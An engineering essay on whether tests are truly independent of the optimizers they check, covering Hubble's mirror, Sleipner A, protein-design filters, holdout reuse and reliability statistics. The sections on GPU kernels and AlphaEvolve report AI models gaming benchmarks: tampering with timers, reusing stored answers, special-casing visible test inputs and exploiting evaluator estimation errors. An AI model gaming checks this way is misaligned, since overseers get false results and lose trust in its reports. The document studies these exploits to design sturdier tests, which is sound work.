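Six of the 27 programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst was right on more than 99%. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed together. If every program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, there would have been only about one chance in 5,000 that a million trials would include an input on which eight or more failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, in a passage that the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle quotes.

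They think this happened because people working separately on a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. When asked which parts were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

The experiment covered one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing the work. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that people should use the technique with care and allow for correlated errors when they estimate reliability, so a second version could still help. The question of correlated errors has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports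 that people have started generating many programs from one specification. A team could get a second simulator in the same way, but it would need evidence that the two fail on different inputs.

Some of the systems that Knight and Leveson describe make good use of two program versions without relying heavily on their agreement. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and if their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects and the crew uses other procedures. A Swedish railway system turns the signals red when its two programs disagree. In both cases, the safe response begins without anyone having to decide which program is right.

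### Hubble's mirror

Staff at Perkin-Elmer, which made the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope, had to decide which measuring instrument was right, and they chose wrongly. The telescope went into orbit in April 1990 and would not focus properly. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the fault to the shape of the mirror, which Perkin-Elmer had finished polishing nine years earlier. Polishing a mirror is also a search against a score, although no design software was involved in this case. Opticians measure the surface, polish away the errors they find, and repeat until the remaining error is small enough.

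The mirror needed a curve that is hard to measure directly. Opticians therefore use a *null corrector*, an arrangement of lenses or mirrors that makes a correctly shaped mirror look like a simple sphere. Perkin-Elmer designed a new kind for Hubble, with two small mirrors and a lens. The company planned to use this one device both to guide the polishing and to certify the finished mirror, and NASA accepted the plan.

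The spacing between the parts of the device had to be right to 10 micrometres, but the lens was about 1.3 millimetres out of place. NASA's investigators thought they knew why, although the records were missing. To set the spacing, an operator had to reflect light off the polished end of a metal rod, through a small hole in a cap. Some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away, and the operator probably picked up a reflection from the cap instead. The lens then wouldn't adjust far enough to reach the position given by this mistaken measurement, so someone inserted spacers.

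According to the device's measurements, the mirror matched the template to better than 0.014 of a wavelength of light, which beat the contract specification. Its real error was about 0.4 of a wavelength, roughly thirty times as large. The template had the wrong shape, so further polishing would only have brought the mirror closer to that shape.

Two other instruments showed the error at the time. One was an *inverse null corrector*, which the opticians used for alignment. It imitates a perfect mirror, so they should have seen no distortion when they placed it under the main device, but they saw a clear one. The other was an older type of null corrector, made only of lenses, which they used to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. It also showed a distortion that a correct mirror would not have produced. Perkin-Elmer's staff blamed the instruments both times. They regarded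 the main device as "certified" and the others as "uncertified", although NASA's investigators could find no document certifying the main device.

The staff saw little value in a less precise check because they believed that only the main device could measure to a hundredth of a wavelength, as the job required. But an instrument too coarse to confirm fine work can still detect a large error. NASA's later analysis put the accuracy of the lens-only corrector at 0.02 of a wavelength and that of the inverse corrector at 0.14. Both were accurate enough to reveal an error of 0.4.

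There were other chances to catch the fault. Eastman Kodak had made a backup mirror using null correctors of completely different designs, and either the mirror or the correctors could have served as a cross-check. A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as the optical assembly, but a much simpler test would have exposed an error this large. Late in the project, an advisory group recommended simple tests. Managers didn't take the recommendation seriously, partly because of cost and schedule, but mainly because they didn't believe a gross error was realistically possible.

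### The Sleipner A platform

The engineers who designed Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, had very few checks that could have contradicted their main analysis. The platform's concrete base sank in a fjord on 23 August 1991, while crews were lowering it to prepare for attaching the deck. Nobody was injured, but the loss totaled about $700 million.

The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. Small triangular gaps between the cells filled with water as the structure went down, and the walls around each gap had to withstand the pressure. One of those walls failed. The engineers had calculated its loads by *finite-element analysis*, which divides a structure into many small pieces, 23,000 in this case, and solves for the forces in each. The platform's operator, Statoil, investigated and found that in the area that failed, the calculated shear forces, which tend to make one part of a wall slide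 past the next, were 47% too low (Oil & Gas Journal, *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*, 1991).

A second error also made the wall seem safer than it was. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, explain that the formulas for the wall's strength predicted failure under 120 metres of water, but it failed at about 65. It should have withstood 70 metres safely and, with the usual margin, should not have failed before 105.

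The design software checked several thousand locations against several hundred combinations of loads and picked out the critical ones for engineers to examine by hand. Because it underestimated the load on the ends of these walls and overestimated their strength, it didn't flag them. The manual checks were a second safeguard, but the faulty analysis determined where the engineers looked. The thousands of checks gave little protection because they all depended on the same few calculations.

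Statoil's investigators noted that the engineers had made few independent evaluations of the results. One would have been cheap. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a re-analysis for engineers who use simulation, shows that the shear at the end of the wall follows exactly from symmetry and the balance of forces. Half of the water's push on the wall has to go to each end. An engineer can work that out without a computer, and a discrepancy of nearly half would have been hard to overlook. (NAFEMS gives the understatement as about 45%.)

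Repeating the analysis on a finer mesh is a less certain remedy. NAFEMS tried the common procedure of adding up the stresses across the wall to obtain the shear. Even on its finest mesh, the answers varied by about a fifth of the true value, depending on which stresses it used. Forces taken directly from the corners of the mesh cells gave the right answer. A second analyst with better hardware but the same procedure could therefore have repeated part of the error.

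But the hand calculation alone would not have saved the platform. Statoil's investigators concluded that even correct forces would not have led to a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis. The designers had given the joint the same shear reinforcement as the walls beside it, and had detailed the steel bars at the corners badly. An independent check of the forces would not have shown whether the joint could bear them, so that needed a separate check.

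After the accident, Collins and Vecchio analysed the wall with University of Toronto software that used a different model of how reinforced concrete behaves. Its first run predicted failure at 62 metres of water, close to the actual 65. This is encouraging for independent simulation, although Collins and Vecchio already knew which wall to examine. Engineers didn't have time to find and fix the faults in the original software before designing the replacement platform, so they designed it largely by hand, with methods from twenty years earlier.

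### A second neural network as the check

In protein design, researchers often check one learned model with another. *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information* (Li, Vlachos and Bryant, 2025) presents EvoBind2, a program that designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) to stick to a chosen protein. It starts from a random sequence and changes one amino acid at a time. After each change, a modified version of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's network for predicting protein structures, predicts how the peptide and its target fit together. EvoBind2 keeps the change if it improves a score that combines how close the peptide lies to the target with how confident the network is. Each search lasts 1,000 rounds.

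Some of the resulting sequences score very well but don't bind. Li and colleagues call these *adversarial designs*. As a safeguard, they run each design through a second network, AlphaFold-Multimer, which DeepMind developed for complexes of several proteins. They argue that two networks trained independently and on different data are unlikely to give the same wrong answer.

They tested the safeguard in the laboratory on one target protein. For each of 13 peptide lengths, they made the design that scored best with both EvoBind2 and AlphaFold-Multimer and, for comparison, one that scored well with EvoBind2 but poorly with AlphaFold-Multimer. Five of the 13 designs that scored well with both networks bound the target with at least micromolar strength (a figure caption in the paper gives six), compared with two of the 13 that scored well only with EvoBind2.

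The check seems to have helped, but the sample is small. If the check had no predictive value, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in five, or one in ten using the caption's count. At one peptide length the check was wrong: the peptide that failed the AlphaFold-Multimer check bound well, and the one that passed showed no detectable binding.

The results count more strongly against the claim that two networks would rarely agree on an error. At least seven of the 13 designs that both networks approved failed to bind at the required strength, so they jointly approved more failed designs than good ones. The two networks were also less independent than the argument suggests. Both belong to the AlphaFold family, have closely related architectures, and learned largely from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures.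 Any shortage of examples of short peptides bound to proteins in that archive would therefore affect both networks.

These results don't give a correlation to put into the formula. Li and colleagues chose designs from the two extremes and did not sample all the failures, so their data can't show what fraction of EvoBind2's bad designs the second network would catch. The failures may also have had causes outside both networks, such as the extra protein fused to the target for the experiment. The most useful finding for an assessor may be that a check can rank successes very well and still miss failures. AlphaFold-Multimer's score ranked the seven peptides with measurable binding almost perfectly by strength, but neither it nor any other computed measure cleanly separated peptides that bound from those that didn't.

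In one antibody study, a design passed a related check but was wrong. Bennett, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion*, used a network called RFdiffusion to design small antibodies for particular sites on viruses and toxins. They filtered the designs with a second network, RoseTTAFold2, which predicted each design's structure from its sequence, and they favored designs whose predicted structure matched the intended one. Both networks had been trained on the entire Protein Data Bank, and the team had then trained both further on antibodies.

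Bennett and colleagues also gave the filter one of the designer's assumptions, the site on the target where the antibody was supposed to bind, because without it the filter's predictions were rarely confident or accurate. In trials on known structures, 80.3% of its confident predictions were close to the truth when it received the whole binding site, compared with 52.6% when it received a tenth of the site. The filter was therefore poorly suited to detecting when an antibody would bind somewhere else.

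One antibody designed to bind the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 passed both the filter and a laboratory check. When the team added another protein already known to bind at the intended site, the antibody could no longer attach, so it evidently bound there. The team then evolved a stronger version and examined it by electron microscopy. This version bound the right site but in the wrong orientation, and mostly through its framework rather than the loops that RFdiffusion had designed. The laboratory check was independent of both networks, but it tested only where the antibody bound, not its orientation or which parts of it made contact.

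DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 after the design work, and Bennett and colleagues then tried it on their antibodies. Its prediction for the failed design resembled the orientation seen under the microscope, so using it as a filter would have led them to reject the design. In about 86% of pairs of one antibody that bound and one that didn't, AlphaFold 3's confidence score was higher for the one that bound.

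AlphaFold 3 also learned from the Protein Data Bank, so overlapping training data doesn't guarantee overlapping errors. A better model can avoid a mistake that two earlier ones shared. But this comparison was retrospective. Most of the successful binders in it were for a single target, influenza, and only one antibody supports the claim that AlphaFold 3 can detect wrong orientations. RFdiffusion's designs also hadn't been filtered with AlphaFold 3 at that point. Once designers routinely use a model to filter designs, its accuracy on older designs may overstate its accuracy on new ones.

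### Questions for an assessor

Someone judging whether a test is independent of a particular optimizer could ask the following.

1. What do the evaluator and the test have in common? The assessor should trace both back through their code, mesh, material data, training data, assumed loads and specification. Different product names or suppliers prove little. The test can't be relied on to question anything that appears in both histories.

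2. Does the test reject designs that it ought to reject? Engineers can submit a design that deliberately exploits a known error in the evaluator, like the bracket with the thin rib. If it passes, the test shares the error. If it fails, the test is clear of that error but perhaps not of others. The best evidence about unknown errors is the history of optimized designs that the evaluator approved and that later proved faulty. The share of those that the test caught is a direct estimate of *d*, though often from only a handful of cases.

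3. Who chose what to check? On Sleipner A, the analysis under review picked the locations for manual checks. Engineers should choose at least some of them before they see its results, from their own understanding of where such a structure is likely to fail.

4. Is there a crude check that shares almost nothing with the evaluator? Its accuracy only has to match the smallest error that would be dangerous. A hand calculation good to 10% can't confirm that a new wing is 2% better, but it can show that a wall will carry nearly twice the predicted load.

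5. Did anyone write down the expected result before the test? Perkin-Elmer's procedures mostly didn't specify what its optical tests should show, and NASA found that inexperienced staff couldn't recognize an unacceptable result when they had one. A prediction made in advance, with a tolerance, makes a discrepancy harder to explain away.

6. Who may overrule a test that disagrees? At Perkin-Elmer, the division that made the mirror could do so without outside review. Some of its technical staff were deeply concerned about the conflicting measurements, but the matter went no further than the division's own managers. The quality-assurance staff were not experts in optics, had no access to the area where the measuring devices were assembled, and reported to the project's manager. NASA's investigators recommended that quality staff be fully qualified, have clear authority to stop work and report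 to top management by a separate route.

The person who overrules a test should also have to show what is wrong with it, using evidence that doesn't come from the evaluator. The evaluator's greater precision isn't enough, because a precise instrument can still give wrong results. In Hubble's case, dismissing the warnings meant assuming that two differently built instruments were both faulty and the main device was not. Investigators resolved the question in 1990 by measuring the lens's position in two different ways, without taking the device apart. The assessor should treat the design as having failed until someone produces such evidence, much as the Swedish railway keeps its signals at red.

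## Keeping the optimizer from searching against the test

A test that shares no errors with the evaluator can still lose its independence if engineers keep using it to choose designs. Suppose a team tests an optimizer's best wing in a wind tunnel and it fails. The team reruns the search from a different starting point, tests the next winner, and repeats this until a wing passes. The team is now selecting wings by their tunnel results as well as the evaluator's scores. If the tunnel makes certain shapes look better than they are, perhaps because its walls disturb the airflow, repeated testing will favour those shapes.

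### How repeated use weakens a test

Suppose a test wrongly passes a fraction *p* of gamed designs, and its mistakes on different designs are independent. If the search submits *k* gamed designs, then

P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a test wrongly passes 2% of bad designs, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The chance first exceeds one half at the 35th try.

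| Gamed designs submitted | Test misses 2% | Test misses 0.1% | Test misses 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 87% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

Adding some sound designs doesn't help much if the gamed ones score higher. Suppose 90 of the 100 submissions are gamed, and the other ten are sound and always pass. On average fewer than two gamed designs pass, so most passing designs are sound. But if the team builds the passing design with the best score, it will build a gamed one about 84% of the time.

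Assuming independence is too pessimistic for near-copies that share a flaw, because the chance that any of them passes stays close to 2%. But an optimizer that changes its designs after each failure tries different flaws.

The assumption can also be too optimistic, because test results can guide the search towards the test's mistakes. Suppose a test has a blind spot that a design reaches only if 20 yes-or-no features are all set correctly. Random guessing would find it about once in a million tries. If the test returns a score that rises slightly with each correct setting, the optimizer can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that help, and reach the blind spot in about 21 tests. A pass-or-fail result would give the optimizer almost no guidance.

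An optimizer can search against the test without a direct connection to it. An engineer who reads a test report and then adjusts a penalty in the objective passes some information about the test to the search. A team does the same when it starts each new search from the designs that passed last time.

### The reusable holdout

Statisticians have the same difficulty with *holdout data*, the records they set aside to check a model after fitting it to other records. Each time an analyst revises the model in response to its holdout results, it fits that particular holdout a little better.

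In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed how much using the holdout to choose a model can inflate the model's accuracy on it. They generated data with random labels, so no model could really do better than 50%. An analyst who chose variables by consulting both the training data and the holdout still got a model that seemed right more than 60% of the time on the holdout.

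Their remedy puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm calculates it on both the training data and the holdout. If the two answers agree to within a slightly randomized threshold, the algorithm returns the training answer, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. After a fixed number of disagreements, the analyst needs fresh data. Dwork and colleagues proved that the answers stay accurate through a very large number of questions, as long as only a limited number reveal a disagreement.

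Few engineering teams could use the algorithm as it stands. Its proof assumes a holdout of many independent records from the population of interest, which a team with three prototypes doesn't have. But like the algorithm, engineers can reveal as little as possible about each test and limit the number of times a result may influence the search.

### A circuit that depended on one chip

An optimizer can also search against a physical test. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The search loaded each candidate onto a real reconfigurable chip, played it the tones and scored its output, without any simulation. After several thousand generations, it had produced a circuit that distinguished the tones almost perfectly, using a small block of the chip's cells and no clock to coordinate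 them.

Some of those cells had no visible connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It also worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip, or when the temperature went outside the range that occurred during the search. The circuit relied on physical peculiarities of the silicon it had evolved on.

Thompson wanted to see what a search would do if it was free to use the physics of the chip, so this was a finding rather than a failed product. The test was also accurate, because the circuit could distinguish the tones on that chip. But a manufacturer would need a circuit that worked on every chip of the same type, and thousands of tests on one chip provided little evidence of that. Thompson later ran searches on several chips at once, at different temperatures, which penalized circuits that relied on any one chip or temperature.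 An engineer still has to try such a circuit on a chip that the search never used to find out whether it will work more widely.

### Exploits in GPU-kernel optimization

The best current measurements come from GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. The optimizer rewrites a kernel to run faster while producing the same output. A test program called a *harness* checks the output and times the run.

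The optimizers in this work are general language models given a narrow task, which limits what the results show about other optimizers. A language model writes code, which can include a special case for the test or interfere with the timer, and it may have read about similar benchmarks during training. None of this applies to a program that only adjusts the dimensions of a wing, so the rates below are not estimates for that kind of program.

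*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) presents NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. The team ran groups of AI agents in rounds to create strong solutions for later entrants to beat. The agents could submit kernels to the benchmark's harness as they worked. Agents in each new round had access to the previous round's valid solutions, so an exploit that got past the checks could become a starting point for further work.

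The checks flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Kind of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altering the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reusing stored answers during the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |
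| Other kinds | 29 | 0.7% |

The checks caught these exploits, but the number they missed is unknown. The exploits also vary in seriousness. A kernel that returns a stored answer skips the computation entirely, but lower precision can be a legitimate choice, and Lin and colleagues allow it when the input and output formats match and the results stay within tight tolerances.

One of their safeguards doesn't weaken with use. They calculate the shortest time in which the processor could do the job, based on the number of operations and the amount of data involved. If a kernel appears to beat that limit, they look for an exploit or for a mistake in the limit. The agents can't change the limit by trying more kernels, but the check only catches exploits that make a kernel appear impossibly fast.

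### What a hidden test caught

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured what a hidden test adds. It gave seven language models the 250 problems in KernelBench, an existing benchmark whose standard prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs. It checked each kernel the models wrote on the original inputs and on three altered versions, with the numbers tripled, divided by 100, or reversed in sign.

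A hidden test has to vary whatever the exploit depends on. One problem asks for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The visible test used no negative numbers, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged and appeared to run 374 times faster than the standard version. Inputs with reversed signs exposed the shortcut. Changing the input size would not have, because the kernel took the shortcut only at the size used in the visible test and did the calculation properly at other sizes.

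On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one model produced a kernel that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. Some of these kernels contained ordinary mistakes, such as a formula that becomes inaccurate for very large or very small numbers, so the 14% is not a rate of gaming.

Zhang and colleagues also made the comparison fairer by switching on a hardware feature that speeds up the standard software the kernels were meant to replace. With this change and the hidden tests, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times that of the standard software to 0.88 times. The fairer comparison accounted for most of the drop, and the hidden tests for much less.

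After both corrections, 453 winning kernels still beat the standard software. Two language models reviewed each kernel's code, and both flagged the same six. The researchers examined those six by hand, confirmed four as exploits (0.9% of the 453) and cleared two as normal engineering practice. Two of the four exploits had gained almost no speed from the shortcut.

The 0.9% figure depends on what counts as an exploit. One reviewing model flagged eight further kernels that the other passed. Zhang and colleagues describe these as incorrect simplifications whose outputs happened to stay within the permitted error, and don't count them as gaming. Someone who needs correct kernels would count them, which brings the total to 12, or about 2.6%.

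The models also had little opportunity to search against the hidden tests. Each wrote five kernels per problem without feedback, and the researchers kept the fastest one that passed. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden test it had failed could adjust its kernel to pass that test without fixing the underlying fault. The low rate of surviving exploits is therefore evidence of how a hidden test performs before models have had much chance to search against it. The sixteenfold difference between this rate and NVIDIA's 14.5% doesn't measure the effect of feedback, because NVIDIA's figure counts rejected submissions rather than exploits that survived.

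A hidden test also can't help if the task is faulty. In three of the 250 problems, the specified calculation produces zero for every input. GPT-5.5 returned zero without doing the calculation, with apparent speedups of 34 to 235 times. Those answers were correct and would have passed any test of the output, so Zhang and colleagues removed the three problems from the benchmark.

### Loopholes in mathematical searches

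Mathematicians have met similar loopholes with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems and saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes arose because a condition that must hold everywhere was checked at only a limited number of points. For example, a function that has to be positive everywhere can pass such a check and still be negative between the points.

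The clearest case was the first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted. AlphaEvolve had to propose a function, and the evaluator estimated certain integrals of it numerically. Every search eventually arrived at a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and earned an impossibly high score. They did not rerun the problem with a fix. They write that next time they would allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, which had worked well on several related problems. The integrals in those problems reduce to exact sums for such functions, so there is no estimation error to exploit.

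On other problems they used a more accurate check. Some of these involve finding where a function last changes sign, and rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can misplace this point. For one such problem they compared a fast evaluator that rounds with a slower one that uses exact fractions. For a related one they found they needed the greater precision. On a problem about polynomials, they sampled each candidate at relatively few points during the search, then checked the finished results at more points.

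The mathematicians could sometimes finish with a proof. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. The search found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions with only a tiny numerical overlap, and a mathematical argument then showed that an exact arrangement exists nearby. In another case, one AI system wrote a proof for a construction that AlphaEvolve had found, and another translated the proof into a form that a computer could check line by line. When the proofs became too difficult for that, the mathematicians checked them by hand.

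A correct proof passes no false claims, so *p* is zero in the formula above and the search can try any number of candidates. Engineers can do something similar for properties they can check exactly, such as whether two parts of a drawing overlap, but not for most questions about how a physical product will behave.

A surprising result can reveal the researchers' own mistake rather than a loophole in the test. On another problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what Georgiev and colleagues believed to be the complete answer. When they examined the polynomials, they found that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions, a mistake they would have kept if they had blocked the result as cheating.

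### Procedures and their costs

A *held-back test* is one that the team chooses before the search begins and runs only after settling on a design. The team has to keep the test and its results away from the optimizer and from anyone who tunes it. Re-scoring the top twenty designs to choose among them is part of the search, so it can't count as the held-back test. The held-back test should use material or hardware that wasn't used in the search, such as a different batch of material, another test rig or a new chip.

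To keep a test separate from the search, the team can't use its results to improve the evaluator or the design. If a design fails and the team changes something in response, that test has become part of the search and the team needs another. With physical products, this can mean more prototypes and more time on the test rig.

Teams can also hide too much of the test from the optimizer. For the four confirmed exploits, Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and their exact dimensions from the prompt and asked for new kernels, and none of the exploits returned. But someone had to describe the expected inputs by hand for each problem, so they did this only for those four. Legitimate kernels also run faster when their programmer knows the exact dimensions, which is why the hidden tests vary the input values but keep the dimensions fixed. Similarly, an aircraft designer needs to know the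 cruising speed but not the exact sequence of gusts in the final test.

A *budget of test uses* limits how often results may influence the search. The formula gives a starting point: if a test misses 2% of gamed designs and the team accepts a 10% chance that one gets through, it can allow five tries. Allowing 100 tries at the same risk requires a test that misses only about 0.1%. These numbers assume that the test's mistakes are independent and that its results don't guide the search, so a team whose optimizer receives detailed scores should allow fewer tries.

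The team should decide in advance how many tries it will allow against the test, and count every result that changes what anyone tries next. If it runs out of tries without an approved design, it will have to pay for a new test or explain why it is accepting more risk. Reporting only a pass or fail lets the team use the test more times, but gives engineers less help finding the fault. When they need the full report to repair the evaluator, they should treat the test as used up.

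*Separating the scoring code from the optimizer* means running it where the optimizer and its designs can't read or change it. This is easy when the design is a drawing and harder when it is a program that has to run to be scored. Lin and colleagues run each kernel in its own process, prepare the correct answers separately, and check after the run that the timing functions are unchanged. Separation mainly prevents tampering, which accounted for 134 of their 589 rejections. It doesn't prevent a kernel from calculating at too low a precision, because that fault is in the kernel itself.

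The restrictions can also penalize legitimate designs. To stop kernels from hiding work from the timer, Lin and colleagues banned a standard method of running several streams of work at once, so some legitimate kernels may be unable to match the solutions they have to beat. Lin and colleagues consider this acceptable because the large calculations they care most about usually gain little from the method. They still need people to review every kernel proposed as a new solution to beat, since new exploits occasionally get past the automatic checks.

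## Measuring how long a failure takes to show

A test can pass a faulty design if the fault takes longer to appear than the test lasts, even when the test shares no errors with the evaluator and stays hidden from the optimizer until the design is final. A bracket that holds its load for a week on a test rig may crack after three years on a machine. An assessor therefore needs to know when each kind of failure would first show.

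| Where the failure first shows | Usual wait | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In a better simulation | Minutes to days | An overstated lift-to-drag ratio, a stress that a coarse mesh missed |
| On a prototype | Days to months | A part that buckles, overheats or doesn't fit |
| Under accelerated ageing | Weeks to months | Fatigue cracks, worn bearings, brittle plastic |
| In service | Years | Corrosion and fatigue acting together, harm to people who don't use the product |

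These waits are rough estimates. Prototypes are also slow in some industries, such as chipmaking, where each redesign has to go back through the factory. The argument for testing before use works best for failures that show up in a simulation or on a prototype, because engineers find them before any customer has the product.

### Why a search leaves slow failures behind

A simulation can calculate stiffness, strength and weight quickly, so proxies often include them and leave out fatigue and corrosion. The search then removes any material that isn't needed for stiffness or strength, including material that would have made the part last.

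Suppose a metal strut is under a repeated pull, and the strength requirement leaves room to cut its cross-section by 20%. The stress in the remaining metal rises by 25%. Over a wide range of stresses, fatigue life roughly follows

life ∝ 1 / stress^*m*

where *m* is about 3 for many welded steel joints and often higher for smooth parts. If *m* is 5, the strut's life falls by a factor of 1.25⁵, or about three. A strut that would have lasted 30 years now lasts ten, yet on the day of the strength test it is simply a lighter strut that passes.

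Corrosion works in a similar way. A pipe that needs a 2 mm wall to hold its pressure and loses 0.1 mm a year will last 30 years if its wall starts at 5 mm. If the optimizer trims the wall to 3 mm, the pipe will last 10 years, but both versions will hold their pressure when new.

A human designer might have kept the thicker wall out of habit, or because an older pipe once leaked. The optimizer doesn't take such experience into account unless someone writes it into the constraints. The fast simulator for Flynn's genetic circuits similarly left out growth.

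*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on this imbalance. He describes trial and error and predictive modelling as powerful ways to achieve "any goal that can be easily measured over short time periods". His examples are social, such as reducing reported crimes rather than preventing crime, but the description also fits the strut.

The scored and unscored properties don't always conflict. A search that rounds off a sharp corner to reduce peak stress will usually improve fatigue life as well. For each slow failure, the assessor has to check whether the changes that raise the score also make that failure happen sooner. Adding a fatigue calculation to the proxy helps if the calculation is sound, but it also gives the optimizer another model whose errors it can exploit.

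### Units in service at the first sign

If a factory ships a steady number of units and a flaw shows only at a certain age, then

units in service at the first sign = units shipped per month × months until the flaw shows

If a manufacturer ships 2,000 units a month, a flaw that takes 18 months to show will be in 36,000 units before anyone sees it. If the manufacturer then needs four months to trace the cause and stop shipping, the number rises to 44,000.

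Most of those units will still be working, so a recall can prevent most of the failures, but only if the manufacturer repairs them quickly. If every unit fails at 18 months, they will fail at the rate they shipped, 2,000 a month. To repair units before they fail, the manufacturer has to start with the oldest and repair at least 2,000 a month.

For harm that accumulates while a product runs, such as pollution, the total time in use matters more than the number of units. By month 18 the average unit has been in service for nine months, which makes 324,000 unit-months. Doubling the delay to 36 months doubles the units to 72,000 but quadruples the unit-months to about 1.3 million.

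### The rule of three

Some failures have no typical age and can happen at any time, at a low and steady rate. Here the assessor needs to know how long a test has to run without a failure before it supports a claim about that rate. If a product fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it gets through *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). To rule out a rate of λ or worse with 95% confidence, the test has to last long enough that a product that bad would get through it only 5% of the time:

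e^(−λ*t*) = 0.05, so *t* = 2.996/λ, or about 3/λ

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
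| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The last column is valid only if the failure rate is constant. Running a hundred struts for 300 hours each adds up to 30,000 hours, but it can't detect a crack that starts at hour 5,000. For anything that wears out, at least some units have to run for as long as customers will use them. A supplier who reports only total hours may be hiding this problem, so the assessor should ask how long the oldest unit ran.

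A product that only just meets the requirement, with a true rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, has only a 5% chance of passing this test by running for 30,000 hours without a failure. A product with a tenth of that failure rate still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once. After one failure, the team needs about 47,000 hours in total to make the same claim. That total is valid only if the team leaves the design unchanged, because hours on the old version don't automatically count for a repaired one.

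### Flight software and driverless cars

For some products, nobody can run the test for long enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. That is over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The rule of three would require a test about three times as long, with no failures.

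One possible solution is to test a program, fix each bug as it is found, and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after testers removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would show up so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

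Running tests faster than real time helps with systems that receive inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system receiving one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, while one receiving ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. Flight controls are among the fast systems. Slower systems also tend to do more work per input, and somebody has to determine whether each answer was right.

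Computing has become far cheaper since they wrote in 1993. A million processors, each running a flight program 100 times faster than real time, would complete ten billion hours in about four days. But a simulator would have to supply the inputs, so the result would be only as good as the simulator's model of real flights, and the problem of shared errors would return.

Butler and Finelli's argument applies to extreme reliability requirements. They class failure rates between one per thousand hours and one per ten million hours as moderate, and testing can measure at least the higher rates in that range. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says that the reliability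 levels that can be justified scientifically are relatively modest.

Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, that would take about 12.5 years.

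Real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. If the rate matched that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die. That would take the same 100 cars 400 years, and safer cars would need longer because deaths would be rarer.

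Injuries are much easier to measure. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, by the rule of three, a team would need only about four million injury-free miles, which 100 cars could drive in a little over two months. A team can therefore learn a lot about common failures before release but very little about the rarest and worst ones.

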